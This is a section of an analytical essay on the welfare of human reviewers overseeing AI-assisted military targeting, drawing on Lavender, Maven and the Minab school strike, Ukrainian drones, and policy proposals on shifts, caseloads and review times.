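The remark fits the relief theory and moral distancing equally well. The officer was comparing the machine with grieving colleagues, not with a machine whose reasoning the officer could follow, so the remark doesn't show that opacity made the work easier. The officer was also speaking within six months of the events, too soon to know whether the ease would last.

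The Israeli military rejected this description. It told *The Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack, and that analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that it is lawful.

The two sides agree that software compiled information about suspected militants and that a person reviewed it, but they disagree about how thorough the review was. Both descriptions could be partly accurate if written rules required an independent examination and officers under pressure cut it to 20 seconds. The claim that Lavender rated people is harder to reconcile with the denial.

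Six officers with first-hand knowledge are better evidence than one, but Abraham found all six and *The Guardian* worked from his interviews, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's memory of one period. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an essay that calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons, Hehir (2026) writes more generally that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on each approval. Readers could easily mistake a description of some officers' work for a measured average. The military's denial also has a weakness, because it cites rules but gives no actual review times.

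### Maven and the campaign against Iran

In the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to senior officials cited by Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Palantir, an American data company, built Maven under a contract worth $1.3 billion. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface. Maven also classifies targets and recommends weapons. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helps rank the targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

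Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, compared the system's display to Google Earth in an NPR interview copied by Stealth Edit Watch. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that users plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days.

The pace for each reviewer is less certain. *Project Maven*, a page on a personal website, cites a senior targeting officer's estimate that an analyst could process about 80 potential targets an hour with the software, compared with 30 without it. That would cut the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The source is weak, and the officer was estimating what an analyst could do rather than reporting what analysts did in the war.

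The total number of strikes is better supported, though largely by the attackers' own claims. Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, according to Military Times. Targets prepared before the war could explain much of the rest of that day's total, but they explain the following days less well. Hehir reports that the United States and Israel claimed to have struck 4,000 targets in the first four days. That was more than the coalition against Islamic State struck in the first six months of its bombing.

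Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, according to Defense Department data cited by Military Times. The less reliable software in Wohleber's drone experiment was about as accurate. A vehicle that Maven misidentifies may never become a target, but someone still has to catch the error, and reviewers receive more errors per hour when the software works faster.

Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* quotes a statement from 11 March in which officials promised that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when. The statement covers who had the authority, but not how long they had to decide or what they could check.

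*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) distinguishes two questions in British targeting doctrine. A legal adviser asks whether the military could lawfully carry out a strike, and a policy adviser asks whether it should. There is no fixed rule for answering the second question. A lawful strike might still turn a local community against the forces that depend on its help. An operator with 45 seconds could read a drafted legal justification but would barely have begun to consider whether the strike was wise. If she later regretted a lawful strike, she would probably be thinking about the policy question, which she had no time to consider.

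### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. By 2016 a wall separated them, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, and by 2026 the school had its own website.

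American databases still listed the site of the Minab school as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst noticed some of the changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Satellite images showed a playground and sports markings, but Semafor points out that reviewers who had the old information and didn't compare recent images with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

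The information that should have stopped the strike was in plain language on another government computer, so this was a different problem from a neural network that nobody can interpret. If a reviewer had checked the software's reason for marking the site as a target, they would presumably have found the same outdated classification. That explanation would have accurately reflected how the software worked but been wrong about the site.

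Investigators and reporters disagree about how much AI contributed. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, also summarising Bloomberg, reports that officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame because they had given Maven outdated data.

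These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People may have failed to update the database and then assumed that the software would detect the outdated information. That would be a form of automation bias that the experiments on lethal decisions did not test, because their participants accepted or rejected advice they could see. At Minab, some staff may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that Maven had checked the intelligence, although its maker, Palantir, did not regard that as the software's job. After the attack, the company built tools to look for inconsistencies in the intelligence, according to a source cited by Bloomberg.

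The New Indian Express is careful to say that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school. Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had any role. The claims can be sorted by how well the public evidence supports them:

| Claim about the strike | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Several news organisations cite US officials |
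| The targeting intelligence was years out of date | Separate reporting by CNN, Semafor and Bloomberg, all from unnamed officials |
| Staff relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence | Officials who spoke to Bloomberg, with no published report |
| AI selected the school without human direction | Not established |

Many of the articles repeat Bloomberg's findings, so there is less evidence than the number of articles suggests. Some also leave out qualifications. For example, a summary labelled as AI-generated at the top of The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* states as fact that over-use of AI contributed to the attack, while the article itself attributes the claim to Bloomberg's investigation.

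The people involved have waited a long time for an answer. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike. CNN reported, in an article carried by KEYT, that Central Command received the findings in April but wanted to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In October the Pentagon still had not published its report, and officials planned to hold it until after the midterm elections.

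Waiting more than seven months to learn whether an inquiry blames you could itself cause strain. A UN fact-finding mission added to the pressure when it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to the moral crumple zone theory, the last people to approve the target will be blamed. So far no one has been publicly blamed, perhaps because so many people contributed to the error. The analyst who recorded the changes in 2019 might have as much reason for distress as anyone who approved the strike, because the analyst did the job correctly and children died anyway. This is close to what Shay meant by betrayal.

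All of this is inference about people reporters have not been able to name. No published account describes how any of them is doing or how long any reviewer spent on the target.

### Testimony on human approval

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, the person who approves a strike may be responsible for it without controlling it, a condition Kirkpatrick linked to moral injury.

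The hearing page for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists the subject as human rights and humanitarian law, not operators' health. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three research or academic institutions. None is listed as a serving operator, although one, Joe Chapa, used to fly Predator drones for the US Air Force.

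The commission also placed Abraham's article about Lavender on the record, so the accounts of six anonymous Israeli officers are now evidence in an American debate about different software used under different rules. The accounts show what can happen when a military treats approval as a formality, but they can't show that American reviewers worked the same way in Iran. Bateman and Manson (2026) point out in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that key details of that campaign remain hidden from the public.

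### Drones with automated guidance in Ukraine

Many Ukrainian attack drones can follow a target by themselves for the last part of the flight. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the video feed, and the software steers the drone into it even if jamming cuts the connection. While the connection holds, the pilot usually knows more about the target than a Patriot crew or a reviewer of Lavender's lists, because the vehicle is visible on the screen. But the guidance is most useful after the video is lost, when the pilot can no longer see what the drone is following or call it off.

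Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Pilots would still have to find most targets themselves. Automation may relieve them of the final seconds of steering but still leave them with the long search and the decision to kill.

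Military Times asked Matviyuk and other Ukrainians who build and operate such drones about the Minab strike. They thought bad coordinates caused it, not an AI malfunction, though Matviyuk acknowledged that he had no inside knowledge of the strike. Their opinion is useful on how targeting fails, but the published article contains nothing about how they sleep or what they think about after a mission.

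No known first-hand or clinical report from 2025 or 2026 describes distress among operators of drones with automated guidance. *A Drone Killed Three Ukrainians. It Was Guided Entirely by A.I.*, an August 2026 report by Andrew Kramer in *The New York Times* that the commission also put on its record, is about people killed by such a weapon rather than its operators.

Incentives may add to the pressure on crews. Hehir describes targeting interfaces that resemble video games and point systems that reward battalions with more weapons for successful strikes. Ukraine runs such a scheme, in which units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for new drones. A pilot who lets an uncertain target go could deprive the unit of equipment it needs to survive, a source of strain that a questionnaire about the software alone would miss.

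Some Ukrainian units fly both manually steered drones and drones with automated guidance, so researchers could compare how the same pilots react to each under similar danger and similar shifts. Studies of American drone crews lack this comparison. The danger would still complicate the results, because Russian forces hunt drone crews, and a pilot's nightmares may be about a shell that nearly killed him rather than about anyone he killed.

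### Who was asked and who chose to speak

Accounts of systems in use describe speed and opacity fairly well because inquiries and reporters look for them. The board that investigated the Tornado wanted to know what the crew saw and how long they had, since those details explained the error and how the crew coped afterwards did not. Reporters covering Minab asked who had verified the target, as did more than 120 members of Congress in a letter to the Pentagon.

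The people who do speak are unlikely to be typical. The officers Abraham interviewed had chosen to talk to a reporter about secret work during an ongoing war. Officers who thought Lavender worked well had less reason to contact him, and some of those most troubled by it may have been unable to talk about it. The officer who said that the machine made the task easier deserves some extra credence because the remark doesn't flatter the speaker. But one person's remark can't show whether most reviewers felt relieved.

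Official interviews have a different bias. A service member who might face discipline has a reason to hide doubts felt before a strike, and might also exaggerate exhaustion to excuse a mistake. Such accounts would not be reliable evidence of strain, even if the Pentagon published the interviews about Minab in full.

Poor records also make later research harder. Hehir reports that when asked about strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been involved. If a military doesn't know which strikes involved AI, nobody can compare the operators who used it with those who did not.

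Investigators have already interviewed service members involved in the Minab strike. A clinician could ask the same people about sleep, guilt and intrusive memories, keep the answers out of any disciplinary file, and repeat the questions a year later. The group would be too small to measure the effect of opacity, but the interviews would provide a direct account of how operators fared after killing the wrong people with the help of an automated system. Every case since the Patriot shootdowns lacks such an account.

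## The case for designing oversight roles around operator welfare

Armed forces already decide how many people review targets, how long they work and what happens if they refuse. Designing these jobs around welfare would mean counting the operator's health among the reasons for those decisions, alongside speed, accuracy and the protection of civilians. The argument for doing so has four premises:

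1. Supervising these systems can harm the people who do it.
2. Strained operators supervise less well.
3. Armed forces owe care to the people they put in these jobs.
4. Changes to the job can reduce the harm.

### How much of the argument has evidence

Surveys of drone crews support the claim that this kind of work can harm people, at least when they work long hours or play a part in civilian deaths. Analysts are also affected. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a study of US intelligence personnel who supported remote strikes, in which those who had seen more graphic events reported more symptoms of traumatic stress and moral injury. But distressed people may remember more of what they saw, and the study doesn't show whether opaque software adds to the harm.

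Strong evidence links poor supervision to lost sleep and long watches, but the evidence linking it to burnout and moral injury is much weaker. In the drone simulator, students using the more reliable software were slightly more accurate when they reported more distress. Distress alone is therefore not enough reason to consider an operator dangerous.

A duty of care toward operators is a moral claim, usually based on the fact that the armed force creates the risk, gives the orders and does not let people simply resign. Operators of opaque systems have a further claim, because the force may also withhold the error rates and strike results that would help them judge their own part in a death. Soldiers accept danger, so the duty cannot be to remove every risk, but it can plausibly be to remove risks that serve no military purpose. For example, a force can justify exhausting a crew during a missile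 attack, but not because it planned the roster badly.

The claim that better job design reduces harm has the least direct evidence. Sleep restores performance, but no known controlled trial has tested whether shorter shifts or smaller caseloads improve target reviewers' health.

Someone who rejects the duty of care could still want better rosters, because tired reviewers miss errors. But only a duty of care gives a reason to protect an operator whose distress never affects her work, or appears only after she has left the service.

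### When the mission or civilians should come first

An armed force exists to win wars, and a family living next door to a target has more at stake than the operator reviewing that target. Fifteen more minutes of review could give a missile launcher time to fire on a city.

Looking after operators usually makes targeting safer too, because an exhausted reviewer is more likely to approve a strike on the wrong house. Where the two goals conflict, the operator's comfort should give way. If operators dislike the safer of two displays, as drivers did in the automated-car experiment, the military should still choose it. A crew under attack should work to its limit, and the military can meet its duty to the crew afterwards with rest and medical care.

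This doesn't justify running every day of a long campaign as if it were the first, because a commander can foresee in the second month that reviewers will need relief in the third.

### When distress is fitting

Someone who has helped to kill a family by mistake perhaps ought to feel terrible about it. Bernard Williams thought so even of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. An armed force that removed this feeling might also lose a safeguard, since dread of killing the wrong person is one reason to check again.

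Much of an operator's strain has nothing to do with conscience. Losing sleep to rotating shifts or fearing blame for someone else's outdated database doesn't make anyone more humane. One test of a measure that relieves strain is whether the operator would still accept it if she knew how it worked. Shorter shifts pass this test, but a policy of never telling reviewers about civilian deaths fails because their calm would depend on not knowing.

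An appropriate feeling can also last too long or become too severe. Regret may lead a reviewer to check more carefully or speak up about a fault, but years of nightmares would not make the reviewer any more likely to do so. Because some distress may be useful, armed forces should not aim for the lowest possible distress score.

### Replacing the operator altogether

Full autonomy might seem the kindest solution because it would eliminate the job that can harm operators. According to NDTV, the American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 says that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

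Someone still has to launch such a weapon. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks and break the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. The commander would have had no screen to watch and no chance to intervene, so autonomy would have moved the problem of responsibility without control from the reviewer to the commander.

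The objection is more persuasive for missile defence. If a person has four seconds and no information beyond the computer's own, putting them in the loop may make them feel guilty without making anyone safer. Commanders might do better to set firm limits on automatic fire in advance and answer for those limits themselves. Even so, protecting the operator's welfare is no evidence that a weapon is safe for civilians, so it can't be the main reason for removing the human.

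### Tools that soldiers do not understand

Soldiers have always used equipment they couldn't explain. A rifleman doesn't need to know metallurgy, so it is fair to ask why opaque software should require special care. The philosopher Nathan Wood makes a similar argument in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), though he is discussing whether military AI must be explainable, not operators' health.

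Many autonomous weapons, such as anti-radiation missiles and ships' close-in guns, contain little or no AI. The guns identify threats mainly by speed and heading. Wood argues that users of these weapons need to know when they will work and when they will fail, but not why. He extends this to some opaque AI, such as software that flies a jet in a dogfight, where it is unlikely to pick the wrong target. The Patriot shootdowns show that a weapon with fairly simple rules can still confuse its crew. They also support his main point, because nobody had taught the crews when to expect a false alarm.

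Wood thinks explanations are most useful to designers and to the engineers who investigate faults. If nobody supervises a weapon during its mission, nobody will read its explanations. A list of explanations prepared beforehand would be too long to use or would leave out situations the weapon might encounter. If somebody does supervise the weapon, explanations can mislead them. He cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which software highlighted the parts of a dog photograph that supported the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and the two sets of highlights looked almost the same.

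He also fears that explanations will make training seem unnecessary. Commanders might assume that someone trained on one system can move to a similar one, or that anyone who reads the explanations carefully can operate the system. The warning is reasonable, but he offers no measurements of how often this happens. He may also underrate the benefit to operators, since people supervising simulated vehicles often performed better when they could see the software's reasons.

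Wood's alternative is familiarity. He can distinguish six ways his dog Buddy sniffs. One means Buddy has found food, which may be poisonous, so Wood must leash him at once. A stranger could read that this sniffing is "faster and more frantic" but would not know what to compare it with. Wood might also predict Buddy's behaviour more accurately than an animal psychologist who could explain it better than he can.

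### Operators as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that operators of opaque military systems think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs, rather than as users of a tool. A handler cannot know what a dog is thinking but still learns when the dog is likely to misbehave.

Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use "trust" to mean that something is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. He argues that an opaque system could be trusted in all of these senses except, it seems, sincerity. Tests can show that it is capable and reliable, and people might call it ethical if it consistently held back when a target was unclear or civilians were close. He concludes that trust does not require transparency, because people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds.

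The proposal gives handlers a role throughout a system's life. During training, they would learn what data the system uses, watch its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would carry out orders with the system but halt a strike if they thought it too dangerous for civilians. Their intuition, formed over months of practice, would serve as a quick check when they had no time to read an explanation. After a mission, they would help technicians find faults and have some say in how the system was retrained.

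Wood acknowledges several differences between dogs and software. One faulty program can run on many weapons at once, so its mistakes can do far more damage than a single dog's. Software can also fail because of bad training data or enemy jamming. Handlers might grow too fond of their machines, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines into danger. He suggests pairing a handler with a program that can move between drones, so that losing a drone would not mean losing the partner. He calls the proposal a sketch and leaves the technical and institutional problems to later work with policymakers and soldiers.

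The proposal could benefit operators' health because handlers would have more knowledge and real authority, which should narrow the gap between responsibility and control. But it also carries a clear danger, because Wood wants handlers to answer for what the system does. If a commander cut their training short or ignored their objections, they would be ideal moral crumple zones, since everyone would already know whom to blame. A military that gave operators the handler's responsibilities without the handler's powers would leave them worse off.

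The analogy with dog handlers also fits some jobs better than others. A drone pilot could train for months with one guidance program, but a target reviewer's software may change every few weeks, so what she learned about it would keep going out of date. She may also never learn that a strike killed the wrong person, whereas a dog's handler sees at once if it bites the wrong person. Without that feedback, she could become more confident without getting better at spotting errors. Researchers could test operators' intuition by asking experienced and new operators to predict a system's failures on cases with known answers.

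### Measures matched to their causes

No single change to the job would address every source of opacity and strain.

| Measure | What it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on shifts | Fatigue, vigilance decrement, burnout | Opacity of any kind |
| Limits on caseload and a minimum review time | Lack of time, high workload | Missing or outdated information |
| Rotation | Boredom, repeated exposure to killing | Loss of familiarity with the system |
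| Authority to refuse or halt | Responsibility without control | Lack of grounds for refusing |
| Feedback after strikes | Secrecy, uncertainty about results | Distress at bad news |
| Training on failures | Models nobody can interpret | New versions with new failures |
| Shared responsibility | Blame and guilt falling on one person | Reliance on the other reviewer |
| Cleared counsellors and chaplains | Secrecy, isolation, trauma, moral injury | The causes within the job |

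Limits on shifts have the best indirect support, from experiments on long watches and lost sleep. CREST notes that most people need seven or eight hours' sleep, and that a regular routine matters most for those on night or rotating shifts. Caseloads must be limited too, because a shift limit will achieve little if the same reviewer faces the unfinished queue the next morning.

A minimum review time directly helps operators who can't follow the AI because they are rushed, and participants in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment caught more errors when they had longer. But a reviewer who has stopped caring can wait out the minimum without checking anything, and a crew facing an incoming missile can't extend the time it has to decide.

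Rotation would expose more reviewers to killing but each of them to less of it. Whether this reduces psychological injury depends on how risk grows with exposure. Suppose four reviewers each take part in five strikes that kill civilians, instead of one reviewer taking part in all 20. If a reviewer's risk rises in proportion to the number of strikes, the expected number of injured reviewers stays the same. If it rises with the square of the number, rotation cuts the expected total to a quarter, since 4 × 5² is 100 and 20² is 400. If the first such strike causes most of the harm, rotation increases the total. Nobody knows which pattern is right, so relieving boredom and fatigue is a safer reason to rotate people.

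Reviewers can refuse in practice only if they have enough time and knowledge to do so and don't suffer for it. A military could check this by recording how often reviewers refuse and what happens to them afterwards. It could also let target nominations lapse when time runs out, so that approval always takes a deliberate act. The same rule would be dangerous in air defence, where failing to fire can kill the people the battery is protecting.

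Feedback lets operators learn which of their judgements were wrong. It may also bring devastating news, so units should plan who delivers it and who stays with the operator afterwards. CREST recommends a short team discussion after a shift about what went well and what to improve, and suggests a stress debriefing after particularly hard missions. Stress debriefing calls for caution because a 2002 Cochrane review of trials, mostly with civilians, found that a single session of psychological debriefing did not prevent PTSD, and one trial found more PTSD a year later among people who had received it. Units can routinely discuss mistakes without making anyone relive a strike.

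Training on failures would have helped the Patriot crews. Operators could start by trying to break their system, as Wood suggests, which takes few resources and no access to the model's inner workings. This may make them more anxious, but they would be better informed than when they were calm.

Two people could share each decision. If each misses 20 percent of unsound nominations and their errors are independent, only 4 percent will get past both. If both consult the same outdated record, as reviewers of the school in Minab might have, the second person may catch nothing that the first missed. Each may also check less carefully because the other is there. Commanders could also share responsibility by signing a statement of the system's known error rate before anyone uses the system. An operator could later show that her superiors had accepted the risk.

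### An invented staffing example

Suppose a unit receives 120 nominations in a 12-hour shift and a proper review takes 15 minutes, which makes 30 hours of work. The unit decides that reviewers should be busy for at most 70 percent of a shift, a rule of thumb that the simulator studies do not establish. Each reviewer can therefore supply 8.4 hours. Dividing 30 by 8.4 gives about 3.6, so the unit needs four reviewers.

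New software then doubles the nominations to 240, which raises the work to 60 hours and the number of reviewers needed to eight. If the unit keeps four, they have 33.6 hours between them, or 8.4 minutes per nomination. The commander could truthfully report that a human still reviews every target and that nobody works longer than before, although the time for each decision has fallen by 44 percent.

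Averages also hide surges. If 40 of the 120 nominations in the earlier example arrive in the first hour, the four reviewers can finish 16 by working without a pause, which leaves 24 waiting. If the other 80 arrive evenly over the rest of the shift, clearing the backlog takes nearly three more hours of uninterrupted work. The unit needs either reviewers in reserve or permission to let some nominations wait.

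Two such shifts a day, seven days a week, add up to 56 individual shifts. Fourteen people could cover them by working four shifts each, or 48 hours a week, before allowing for leave and illness. Twelve people would have to work up to five shifts each, or 60 hours. Cutting two posts would push most of the remaining staff past 50 hours a week. In the 2014 survey of drone crews, working that much was associated with more PTSD symptoms, though the estimate was imprecise. Having two people review every nomination would double the work and bring the number of people on each shift back to eight.

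### Counsellors, leaders and chaplains with clearance

An analyst can't describe a secret strike to a counsellor who lacks clearance. Some American units therefore have mental health, medical and spiritual staff who are cleared and know enough about the mission to discuss it. CREST reports "significant health and mission-performance benefits" but gives no measurements. It also reports that people in these units felt less distressed when their supervisors understood the work and regularly checked on them. This may be because good supervisors reduce distress, or because distressed people judge their supervisors more harshly.

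These staff also advise leaders, which could make operators wary of them. A pilot who fears being grounded might say little to a psychologist who meets the squadron commander every week. It would help if the psychologist reported trends to the commander without naming anyone. Chaplains have an advantage because American military rules protect what people tell them in confidence.

Army chaplains have begun to prepare for the moral and spiritual effects of missions that involve AI. Some of those serving in Europe and Africa attended a conference on the subject in early September 2026, according to Campbell. They discussed the dissociation that can come with flying drones by video, and the possibility that automated systems might leave troops less time to consider the moral consequences of their actions. The conference was small, and experts told Campbell that such efforts would have to grow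 significantly.

Benjamin Reed, a chaplain and ethics instructor, proposes a more ambitious plan in the Army journal article *Chaplains as AI Ethicists in the U.S. Army*. He would train chaplains to assess the ethics of AI systems, advise the teams that develop them and teach the people who use them. The Chaplain Corps has trained ethics specialists for more than three decades, so he thinks it could adapt an existing programme. If unmanned systems spread as the Army expects, every battalion or brigade might need someone with this knowledge.

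Reed's plan is about ethics advice, not care for distressed operators, but the two could help each other. A chaplain who hears three analysts worry about the same fault could tell the developers without naming anyone. But an operator who felt betrayed by a system might not want to confide in the chaplain who had helped to approve it. Reed also says, without much support, that chaplains are especially qualified because faith plays a crucial role in AI development. Operators who are not religious would need someone else to turn to.

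### What policies require

American policy covers what operators should understand in much more detail than their welfare. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", as quoted by Wood, but it sets no maximum shift or caseload and no minimum review time. Its standard of appropriate human judgement is deliberately flexible. Just Security lists factors that affect it, including the time available to engage and the ways the weapon might fail. Exhaustion impairs an operator's judgement, so a military could reasonably add it to the list.

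The targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and gives more attention to preventing civilian harm. The passages Bloomberg reported do not discuss the health of the people who would monitor the AI.

The directive may be changing. It was last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update, due by early September, and a review every year after that. Annual reviews would at least give the department a regular occasion to consider staffing. Congress has separately ordered a study of drone personnel's mental health, which may produce evidence but doesn't itself change work schedules.

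British policy comes closer to addressing operators' welfare. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) makes human-centricity the first of its five ethical principles for AI. The ministry must assess a system's good and bad effects on people, including its own personnel, civilians and targets, throughout the system's life. The policy gives priority to human life and wellbeing, while taking account of military necessity. A reviewer could therefore argue that the ministry should have considered the operator's exhaustion before it bought the software. But the principle sets no limit on strain, so a project team could comply by considering the problem and accepting it.

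NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, has six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which supports an operator's authority to halt it, but none of the six principles is about the operator's health.

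A short binding rule could require every proposal for a targeting system to state the expected number of nominations per hour, the time a proper review takes and the number of reviewers the unit will provide. In the United States, the Autonomous Warfare Command could ask for these figures. The defence secretary announced the command on 30 September 2026 to build autonomous systems and provide them across the military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. If the command asked before buying the software, the budget for a system that doubled nominations would include more reviewers, rather than leaving reviewers with less time for each decision later.
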